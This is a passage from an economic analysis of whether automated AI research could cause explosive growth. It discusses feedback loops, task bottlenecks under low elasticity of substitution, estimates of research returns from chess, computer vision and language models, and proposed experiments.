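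The remaining assumptions mostly affect when explosive growth would begin. The share of output invested isn't part of the condition for explosive growth, but it strongly affects how soon the explosion comes. The simulation uses implausibly high investment rates. From 2022 the world's stock of AI computing power doubled about every seven months. That pace cannot last if it requires a growing share of income, since spending that starts at 1% of output and doubles every year would exceed total output within seven years.

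The simulation also assumes that AI takes over its share of tasks on the first day and that this share never changes. Real firms would need years to reorganise, so the instant start makes the simulated dates too early. However, if AI did all software research, automation in the rest of the economy would probably rise above 5%, which would bring the explosion forward.

The most important assumption may be that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If it is lower, the tasks AI performs carry less weight as AI labour grows, and a sum that starts above one can fall below it. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, but they also show that automating further tasks fast enough could offset them.

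Finally, the model turns output into computing power immediately, but chip factories take years to build. If a factory takes three years, only two rounds of construction fit into the six years before the simulated singularity. While the stock of chips is fixed, only the software term operates, and at r_S = 1 it gives steady exponential growth, not an explosion. Ord's theorem also rules out a literal singularity from any loop unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero. The six-year figure is best read as an illustration of how strong the feedback could be without delays.

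### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these delays explicitly and divides AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other things that make a given chip more useful. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

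The software loop is probably the easiest to automate, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. It is also the fastest, since improvements to a finished model can take days and a new model takes only months to train. Chip research comes next. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and experiments must be done physically. New technology then takes months to reach the factories, and producing a useful number of chips takes many more months. Chip production comes last, because it needs capable robots and new factories.

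AI already contributes to the middle loop by helping to design chips. Google used AlphaChip, a system that produces chip layouts in hours, for four generations of its AI processors, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026). Designing a new chip takes between six months and two years, and two of AlphaChip's developers have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to cut that to a week. If they succeed, design will no longer be the main delay, but manufacturing will take as long as before.

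Forethought's loops correspond roughly to terms in Davidson and colleagues' condition. The software and chip technology loops match the two technological terms. The chip production loop is a physical version of economic feedback, in which robots make more chips instead of firms buying them with profits. The main difference is that Forethought considers loops that AI has fully automated, whereas the condition allows for partial automation.

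Forethought gives a probability that each loop would make progress accelerate by itself, and a probability for the loops in combination:

| Loop | By itself | Together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | about 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | about 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | about 10^5-fold |

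The 50% for software reflects an r of about 1, with wide uncertainty on both sides. For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical r of 5 and lowers it to 3 to count only the contribution of thinking. It then doubles this to 6 because more computing power allows more capable models as well as more copies. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and somewhat further because some experts think present chip technology is nearing its limits. Every step after the first is largely a judgement.

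The argument about chip production doesn't rely on a measured r. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so r starts at one, and any improvement in robot technology raises it above one. Scarce materials could lower it again. Forethought answers that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. But industry has never grown nearly as fast as it would in an explosion. The argument also requires robots that can do every step of making a chip, from mining ore to repairing the machines that print the chips.

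Forethought treats combined loops as accelerating when their r's add up to more than one, which is the condition of Davidson and colleagues with every task in those loops automated. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each would therefore accelerate together, although either would fade on its own. Given this, Forethought's combined probabilities look rather low. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one had an r above one would be 82.5% for the first two loops and 96.5% for all three, even before counting cases where only the sum exceeds one. Forethought's figures are lower because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence didn't help much with research.

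These probabilities are not independent support for the NBER paper, because Davidson is an author of both works and Forethought based its reasoning on an early version of the same mathematics. Forethought also calls its numbers very rough and leaves out regulation and conflict, which would lower them. Still, the ranking seems well founded. More feedback makes acceleration more likely, and the case for an r above one is strongest for the loops that take longest to close.

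The delays might shrink. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days, which Forethought takes as evidence that physical reproduction need not take years. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and the analogy doesn't show when a factory could match that speed. More immediately, a burst of software progress could speed up the slower loops, because better AI could find quicker ways to build factories.

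Forethought considers three sequences plausible. In the first, feedback from software and chip technology is too weak to cause acceleration, so progress continues at about its early-2020s pace until robots can build chip factories, and then gradually becomes extremely fast. In the second, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then stalls while industry catches up. In the third, software improves a millionfold or more within months and shortens the delays in the other feedback loops so much that progress hardly pauses.

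The sequence would also affect who controlled the result. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably one or a few US companies. If progress had to wait for better chips, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also have influence, because their companies are essential to the chip industry. An explosion that depended on building factories quickly would favour countries with large industrial bases and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

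## How unautomated tasks hold back growth

The 13% threshold for explosive growth applies when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly one. When σ is below one, which Aghion and colleagues consider more natural, growth can explode only if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that when productivity rises faster in one industry than in the others, that industry often becomes a smaller part of the economy.

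Suppose that 50 workers make goods, another 50 provide services, and customers want exactly one unit of services with every unit of goods, so that σ is zero. New machines then make the goods workers ten times as productive. Extra goods are useless without services, so workers change jobs until the quantities match again. About 9 people now make goods, 91 provide services, and output has risen by 82%. A second tenfold improvement leaves about one person making goods and raises output by another 9%. Better machines for making goods can never more than double the original output, because 100 workers can provide only twice the services that 50 did.

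The two improvements also make services more expensive relative to goods. A unit of goods now takes a hundredth of the labour it used to, while a unit of services takes the same amount as before, so services cost 100 times as much relative to goods as they did. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the standard real example of a fast-improving industry whose share of output and jobs falls towards zero.

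Services limit output in this economy. If σ is between zero and one, customers will accept somewhat fewer services per unit of goods, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At σ = 0.5, perfect machines for making goods would quadruple output, rather than double it as they would at σ = 0.

### The ceiling on research

The same reasoning applies to research. Let L be the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that machines can do, and X the amount of machine labour, measured in the number of researchers it could replace. If machines spread their work evenly over their tasks and people do the same, each automated task gets X/f units of labour and each remaining task gets L/(1−f). Total research is then

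R = [f (X/f)^ρ + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as machine labour grows without limit. What remains is

(1−f)^(1/ρ) × L/(1−f) = L (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

This ceiling is the most research that L people can produce with unlimited help from machines. The table gives it as a multiple of what the same people could produce without machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same ceiling to study AI research, with a σ of 0.61.

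| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

At 90% automation, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. If σ is zero, that is the only gain. If σ is 0.5, output rises by another factor of ten because abundant machine work partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

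Under the formula, research cannot exceed a certain level, however many machines are added, as long as f stays below 100%. This supports the sceptics, but the ceiling may be so high that it hardly matters for decades. With λ = 1, a hundredfold rise in research effort makes technology advance 100 times as fast at first. Ideas then get harder to find, and technology ends up about 4.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been if r is 0.32, or 100 times as high if r is 1.

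Getting close to the ceiling also takes a lot of machine labour. With 90% automation and σ = 0.5, reaching half the ceiling takes 81 times as much machine labour as human labour, and reaching nine tenths of it takes 729 times as much. If machine labour is scarce, being able to automate more tasks may not help. When there is only as much machine labour as human labour, automating more than half the tasks would leave too little machine labour for each one, and people would go back to doing some of the automated work.

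### One-off and continuing automation

Long-run growth depends on whether automation stops. Aghion and colleagues first consider a one-off rise in f. As machines accumulate, research approaches its new ceiling, which is still proportional to the number of human researchers. If f rises from 50% to 75%, the share of tasks left to people halves, and with σ at 0.5 the ceiling quadruples. This speeds up progress only for a while, because ideas get harder to find. With r = 0.32, technology ends up 56% above its old path but grows no faster than before, which economists call a level effect.

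The result is different if machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining tasks every year. The unautomated share then shrinks exponentially without ever reaching zero, and the ceiling rises by m/(1−σ) a year even if the number of researchers stays the same. If that number grows at rate g_L, technology grows in the long run at

g_A = r [m/(1−σ) + g_L]

Continuing automation raises the growth rate of technology because it works like continually hiring more researchers. At σ = 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to 4% annual growth in the research staff. If the staff is itself growing at 4% and r is 0.32, this automation doubles technology growth from 1.3% to 2.6% a year.

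The formula requires machine labour to grow faster than the ceiling, which in this example means more than 8% a year. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people buy machines with part of output. With a fixed research staff, machine labour then grows fast enough only if β is below one. At the economy-wide β of 3.1 it would grow too slowly, so the machines would also have to keep getting cheaper or better.

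The same process in the production of goods could explain why growth has been so steady despite two centuries of automation. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines start with none of the tasks and each year take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do. Growth settles at about 2% a year. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there, so people still earn about two thirds of income when they do almost none of the tasks. The simulation leaves out improvements to machines at tasks they already do. When these are included, either growth or capital's share generally keeps changing.

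### How fast automation has to be

Automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year raises the growth rate but cannot sustain an explosion, in which machine labour grows faster and faster. Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion can continue despite bottlenecks if the unautomated share of tasks shrinks at least (1−σ) times as fast as machine labour grows relative to human labour.

The ceiling rises relative to human labour at m/(1−σ), where m is now whatever rate the unautomated share is shrinking at. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as machine labour, both measured relative to human labour, research keeps rising in proportion to machine labour, and the feedback is as strong as if there were no bottleneck. For this to happen, each hundredfold rise in machine labour per human researcher requires the unautomated share to fall a hundredfold if σ is zero, tenfold if σ is 0.5, and by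 about 37% if σ is 0.9.

If machine labour doubles every year and σ is 0.5, the unautomated share has to halve every two years. Once machine labour doubles every month, the share has to halve every two months, so automation that is fast enough at the start of an explosion may be too slow later.

If machines can never do some task, the explosion must eventually end, because the unautomated share stops shrinking while machine labour keeps growing. If 1% of research tasks can only ever be done by humans and σ is 0.5, total research levels off at 10,000 times what the same people could do alone, and then grows only as fast as the number of human researchers.

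### Bottlenecks inside a laboratory

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link argument to a single laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour, so he uses that as the machines' starting share of the budget. In his main examples, he sets σ to 0.5 and, where it matters, assumes that machines already do half the tasks.

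| Change | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Only half of the machine tasks improve in this way | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

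In the first case, the laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its money on machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people. Unlimited machine work makes each of them another 1.5 times as productive. The last figure is these two gains combined, a factor of 2.25, multiplied by the hundredfold ceiling for 90% automation. All of these results assume fixed wages. If every laboratory tried to hire more researchers at once, wages would rise and the gains would be smaller.

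Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the change in growth that the Industrial Revolution brought. To achieve this at σ = 0.5, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks humans now do, however good it is at them. If it does 80% of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough. A data centre full of highly capable AI systems could therefore fall short in a field where most of the work happens at a laboratory bench, but it could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

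*Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk by Jones, gives the example of GNoME, an AI system that predicts which combinations of elements form stable materials. GNoME proposed about ten times as many materials as were already known. But finding a candidate is often only the beginning of a research project, and people still have to work out whether the material is useful.

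His evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how a research team's output depends on its individual members, and found a σ below one in all of the hundreds of fields they studied, with a median of about 0.5. He also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This fits a low σ, but if arithmetic were only a small part of economic research, σ would have to be much higher to produce a visible explosion. The example is better evidence that arithmetic alone was not the main obstacle.

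Even if AI transforms some fields of research, the economy still has to combine their results and has its own weak links. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. In the example of goods and services, a tenfold gain in half the economy raised output by only 82%.

Much smaller accelerations would still matter. Growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 in 150 years, while growth of 2.6%, the 44% speed-up in the table, multiplies them by almost 50. AI would have to keep improving to sustain that speed-up for so long.

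### Can people change the tasks?

The ceiling formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. But technology also creates new tasks for people, as *Tasks at Work* (2026) emphasises, and these could slow the fall in the unautomated share. If machines automate 10% of the remaining tasks in a year but new human tasks add back 6%, the share shrinks by only about 4%. In a comment on Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important work.

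New tasks don't necessarily hold back growth, since a laboratory usually adds a task to improve its results, and people don't necessarily have to do them. A machine that can only do arithmetic leaves most new tasks to its users, but a general AI system might be able to do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. The historical pattern is therefore a weaker guide to AI than to earlier machines.

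Firms can also reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. Coey argues that firms instead have strong incentives to aim innovation at the bottlenecks. People and machines may also do the bottleneck tasks together. If AI doubles what researchers can do in the tasks they keep, the ceiling doubles even though the automated share hasn't changed.

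Firms have always had these incentives to raise productivity in services where it grows slowly, and Baumol's cost disease has persisted anyway. Incentives alone are therefore not enough. But earlier machines could not help much with thinking, so this history doesn't show that AI would also fail to make these services more productive.

Reorganisation could also make the early effects of automation misleading. *Workflows and Automation* models a workplace where doing one task keeps workers skilled at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because firms can then hand the whole group over to machines. Small gains from partial automation therefore don't by themselves establish that σ is low, since much larger gains could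 follow.

### Do past estimates apply to AI?

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At 90% automation, increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.61 raises the ceiling almost fourfold, and at 0.9 the ceiling would be ten billion times the human level. No one has measured σ precisely enough to choose between these figures, and the available estimates mostly describe something other than AI doing research. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones varied the people in a team, not the machines. Benjamin Jones argues that the same principles apply to AI, which is reasonable if σ describes how tasks fit together regardless of who or what does them.

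Elasticity estimates based on past capital and labour are harder to apply to AI because they describe how well more tractors or computers made up for fewer workers when those machines could do only some of the tasks. An AI system that can do everything a programmer does is a direct substitute for the programmer, even if programming and experimenting are strict complements. In the model, such a system raises f and leaves σ unchanged. Treating the old elasticity between capital and labour as a limit on f would therefore underestimate what AI could do.

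Coey makes a broader version of this objection. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than forty years of data, but AI might change the model's parameters. It could make past work easier to find and combine, which would lower β, and help researchers avoid dead ends, which would raise λ. Coey calls the evidence so far anecdotal and concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than modeling them.

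Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Benjamin Jones suggests starting with a benchmark that splits research into small tasks, then randomly varying the effort on different tasks and measuring the effect on the final result. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 study scored 21%, but researchers couldn't estimate σ from a higher score later unless they also varied the effort on each task.

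### Will any task stay human?

A task may stay unautomated because machines can't do it or because people don't want them to. A law that requires a person to approve every experiment keeps approval unautomated, however capable the AI is. Unlike a physical limit, people can change such a rule, and the more research it holds up, the more pressure there will be to change it.

An explosion also does not require a date on which machines can do everything. In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it at any finite level of technology. Progress can still explode if every task is eventually automated and this happens quickly enough.

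If a task is never automated, how much it limits research depends on its share of research. With σ = 0.5, a permanent human share of 10% limits research to 100 times the human level, and a share of 0.1% limits it to a million times. Either limit rules out a singularity, but the second allows far more research than people have ever done.

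## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Fully automated AI research on fixed hardware accelerates only if r for software is above 1. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of the ranges around them include 1. Almost all of the estimates come from the same calculation, so the disagreement is mostly about which inputs to use.

### One growth rate divided by another

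On a balanced growth path, the returns to AI software research, r, equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency doubles when new methods achieve the same results with half the computing power.

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software in one of two ways. One is to track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score on a benchmark. The other is to fit a formula that predicts performance from the resources used, and attribute any performance the resources don't explain to better software. *Estimating Idea Production* says neither method is completely satisfactory, because both use a single number to summarize gains that differ from task to task and are often larger on bigger problems.

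Ho and Whitfill give figures for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (1.23 doublings) and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold a year (1.88 doublings). Meanwhile, the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled every year (1.59 doublings).

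To combine staff and computing power into one measure of effort, Ho and Whitfill weight each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI's budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing power's share was 59%. A more careful count gives about 75%, and they settle on roughly two thirds. Effort then doubled ⅔ × 1.88 + ⅓ × 1.23 = 1.66 times a year, and

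r = 1.59 / 1.66 = 0.96

The r of 0.96 assumes that staff and computing power grow together. Counting only staff gives 1.59/1.23, or 1.3. But in a software intelligence explosion, the amount of thinking multiplies while the hardware stays fixed. If the assumed weights are right, only a third of the growth in effort remains, and r falls to 0.96/3, or 0.32. The same company over the same three years therefore has an r of 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32, depending on how we treat computing power. Only the 0.32 describes an explosion on fixed hardware, and it depends on a guess about the weights.

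### What chess shows about the method

Dividing growth rates can mislead even when the data are good. The chess program Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, a ratio of 2.4. But when Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted the whole idea production function to 255 measurements, allowing for random shocks and occasional large jumps, they estimated a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83.

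The two answers differ because Stockfish was not on a balanced growth path. With an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, most of the observed 55% growth is therefore temporary, whereas simple division relies on the assumption that it would last as long as testing kept growing.

Tadepalli calculates that the standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below one even in the best-documented case. Causation is also uncertain, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and some of the apparent effect of testing would then be due to the ideas.

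Still, the chess data contain evidence that effort affects progress. If testing had no influence on progress, a relationship as strong as the observed one would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When Erdil and his co-authors applied similar methods to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on TFP. Effort and TFP had risen together, with a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of changes provided only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations.

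### Estimates for other kinds of software

Most fields of software have no record like Stockfish's. For four of them, *Estimating Idea Production* had only an average rate of progress over periods of four to roughly 20 years. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of practice needed halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. Efficiency doubled every two years in solvers for SAT problems, a type of logic puzzle, and every 6.3 years in linear programming, a standard method for planning problems. The study measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

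One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so the study used Bayesian statistics. It started with a deliberately vague assumption, that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated this on the single observation. The resulting ranges are much narrower, but they are only as reliable as the equation and the data behind them. For SAT solvers, the two-year doubling time was inferred from a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

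Ho and Whitfill used the same approach for three subfields of AI, with the number of published papers as the measure of effort. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the whole 90% interval is above one, which is the strongest published support for acceleration. But the fitted values of λ are also above one, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope r is more reliable than λ or β separately.

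Two other studies start from this kind of evidence and adjust it by judgement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare doubling times in several domains with the growth of research effort. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start mainly from computer vision. They raise the estimate because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, then lower it because computing power for experiments is limited, and arrive at 1.2.

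| Study | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | Research inputs | None given | 1–4 |
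| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | Researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

(The range for chess is a 95% interval. Those for the other fields in the first study, and for Ho and Whitfill, are 90% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71.)

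The table contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Computer vision appears three times, Ho is an author of two of the studies, and Davidson is an author of the other two. Several rows use nearly the same data with different adjustments. The estimates for SAT solvers and linear programming are more independent, but this software has little in common with a language model.

### How much would the range matter?

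Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of r to simulate an explosion. Their model has two other main parameters, the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and how far current software is from the best possible. They put the initial speed-up at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In the model, r falls and progress slows as software nears its limits.

The basic growth equation gives a rough idea of what their range for r implies. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every eight months and automation makes research eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes one month. Suppose also that λ is 1 and there is no ceiling.

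| r | After the switch to automated research |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Three doublings in the first year, then much slower |
| 1.2 | Ten doublings in just over six months |
| 3.6 | Ten doublings in two and a half months, and infinity soon afterwards |

At an r of 0.4, efficiency rises eightfold in the first year, compared with less than threefold before. A low r therefore rules out lasting acceleration but not a large gain in the first year. At the top of the range, the equation is useful for only a few weeks, after which its lack of a ceiling matters more than the value of r.

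### How fast are algorithms improving?

The growth rate of efficiency is as uncertain as the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill's threefold annual gain corresponds to a doubling every 7.6 months. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is equivalent to a gain of more than sixfold a year. Using their doubling time in the OpenAI calculation, with nothing else changed, raises r from 0.96 to 1.6.

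These figures describe the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends more directly on the computing power needed to use a trained model. Tadepalli cites an estimate that this fell 3.2-fold a year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task and the level, partly because chips became cheaper.

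Tadepalli uses a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year for efficiency growth. If we divide the logarithm of each end by the logarithm of staff growth at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year, r ranges from 0.5 to 2.3, before allowing for any uncertainty about effort.

The estimates for language models also assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. An average growth rate can't show whether such a change occurred, or whether r was rising or falling.

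### Which way the errors run

Estimates of r that count researchers but not their computing power are too high, because part of the progress came from running more experiments. Correcting for this makes a large difference. Forethought reports that Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 when they account for it. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divides every estimate by three, which lowers even the one for language models to 0.63. That correction assumes that a lack of additional computing power slows research but never stops it. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the feedback loop could stall whatever the value of r.

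The growth of training runs causes a second upward bias. Some improvements save a much larger share of computing power in large runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues give the Transformer as an example, citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose a new design saves half the computing power in a small run but 90% in a large one. If a company enlarges its runs while adopting the design, it records a tenfold gain, and the usual method attributes all of it to research. On small, fixed hardware, the same design would have produced only a twofold gain.

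Today's largest runs are already big enough to benefit from the Transformer and would remain so if chip production halted, so the bias affects estimates of future advances. If half of the doublings measured so far depended on growing hardware, the estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95 on fixed hardware, though nobody has established that the share is half. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorts advances in language models since about 2017 into those that help at any scale and those that help little, or even do harm, without a lot of computing power. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion may be harder to achieve than it seems, because important advances took large amounts of computing power to develop and validate.

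Ideas from other fields can bias estimates of r in either direction. The Transformer, for instance, uses residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which came largely from work on computer vision. A count of papers on language processing leaves that work out. If the omitted effort grew more slowly than the effort counted, the estimated r is too low. Ho and Whitfill think this is likely for the OpenAI figures, because university researchers gained staff and chips more slowly than AI companies did. If effort including the universities had doubled 1.2 times a year instead of 1.66, the estimated r would be 1.3 instead of 0.96.

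But for a single company that automates its own research, the adjustment could go the other way. The company would have many more researchers while universities carried on as before, so the outside ideas it draws on would not arrive any faster. An r estimated for the whole field would then be too high for the company.

A narrow count also tends to make r too low in a young field. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that the number of people working on a new topic grows very fast at first because it starts near zero, while the wider group whose work contributes to it grows more slowly. Most estimates also cover only the main training run, leaving out later training and the software built around a finished model, both of which have improved a lot. Including them would raise measured progress, and would raise r too unless the effort behind them had grown even faster.

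Because r must fall as software approaches its limits, even an accurate estimate of past r is too high for the later stages of an explosion. We can't tell from past growth rates how soon the fall in r would matter.

The corrections for experiments, and potentially for scale, are large enough to bring most of the table's central estimates below one. The opposing biases could be just as large, but most have not yet been quantified. It is still fair to describe r as near one with wide uncertainty on both sides, but the central estimates above one are weaker evidence for an explosion than they look.

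### Experiments instead of more history

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data. AI companies hired people, bought chips and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. Another year of the same pattern would not separate their effects, but an experiment can, by changing one input and holding the others fixed.

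Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group improves the software. The OpenAI figures can illustrate how the result would affect r. If λ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, a team with ten times the budget should progress about 4.6 times as fast. If it progressed only twice as fast, the weight would be about 0.3, and r on fixed hardware would rise from 0.32 to 0.78. For r to exceed one, ten times the computing power would have to speed up progress by a factor of less than about 1.45. With the quicker 4.5-month doubling time, a factor below 2.7 would be enough.

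Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make discoveries with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit them less. A third kind of experiment would vary the training data and the algorithm separately to measure how much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though they note that AI systems might also be able to produce and check data.

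These experiments also have limits. Only a company that can afford a leading-scale training run can test whether an idea works at that scale. A trial lasting a few months would measure how much computing power helps a team now but not how quickly the team's ideas run out, and r depends on both. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the proposal would produce much that ordinary machine-learning research doesn't already cover, and preferred studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how well systems generalise and whether they can keep learning on the job.

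The main estimates published later in 2026 still relied on historical data. In an October paper, Tadepalli again divided past growth rates, estimating r for efficiency at 1.07, and called for better measurements of efficiency in the leading models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running automated researchers. Such reports would not substitute for a randomised trial, but researchers would no longer have to guess the weights, and OpenAI's r varies between 0.32 and 1.3 depending on that guess.

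## More machine researchers or more capable ones

The formula for research effort on fixed hardware, R = C × A, treats all automated researchers as interchangeable regardless of ability, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the simple model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

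That is roughly true for some work. A thousand students could test a thousand settings for a training run much sooner than one brilliant researcher could. But if none of them can think of a new kind of model, another thousand may not help. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, so increasing it adds machine researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (the automated share f), so increasing it lets those researchers do more kinds of work.

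### Two conditions instead of one

The table below, which uses σ = 0.5, shows why research needs both. Machine labour is expressed as a multiple of the human staff, and each entry gives total research as a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

| Machine labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 100 | 9,107 |

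In the first column, a ten-thousandfold increase in machine labour hardly matters, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the top row, raising capability from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because people and machines together supply only 11 units of labour and using the machines on more tasks spreads them more thinly.

In Tadepalli's model, both kinds of progress depend on the level of AI technology, A. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. With a fixed human staff and fixed hardware, growth explodes if and only if

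λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

To see where these come from, suppose that A doubles. Ideas become harder to find, so R^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the growth rate from falling. Machine labour rises by a factor of 2^η, and the limit that human tasks put on research rises by a factor of 2^(μ/(1−σ)). Research can't grow faster than either of them for long, so λ times the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ) has to be at least β.

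Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. If η is 1 and μ is 0.3, the number of machine researchers grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but the ceiling rises only as A^0.6. Progress eventually slows because of Baumol's cost disease, with human work as the scarce service. If instead μ is 1 and η is 0.6, AI soon does almost everything, but the number of machine researchers grows too slowly, which is the same problem that a human research staff can have.

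Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two returns, and both must exceed one. The efficiency returns are λη/β, which is the ordinary r when η is 1. The capability returns are λμ/((1−σ)β). Tadepalli keeps the simple model's condition and adds a second.

### From the length of tasks to the share automated

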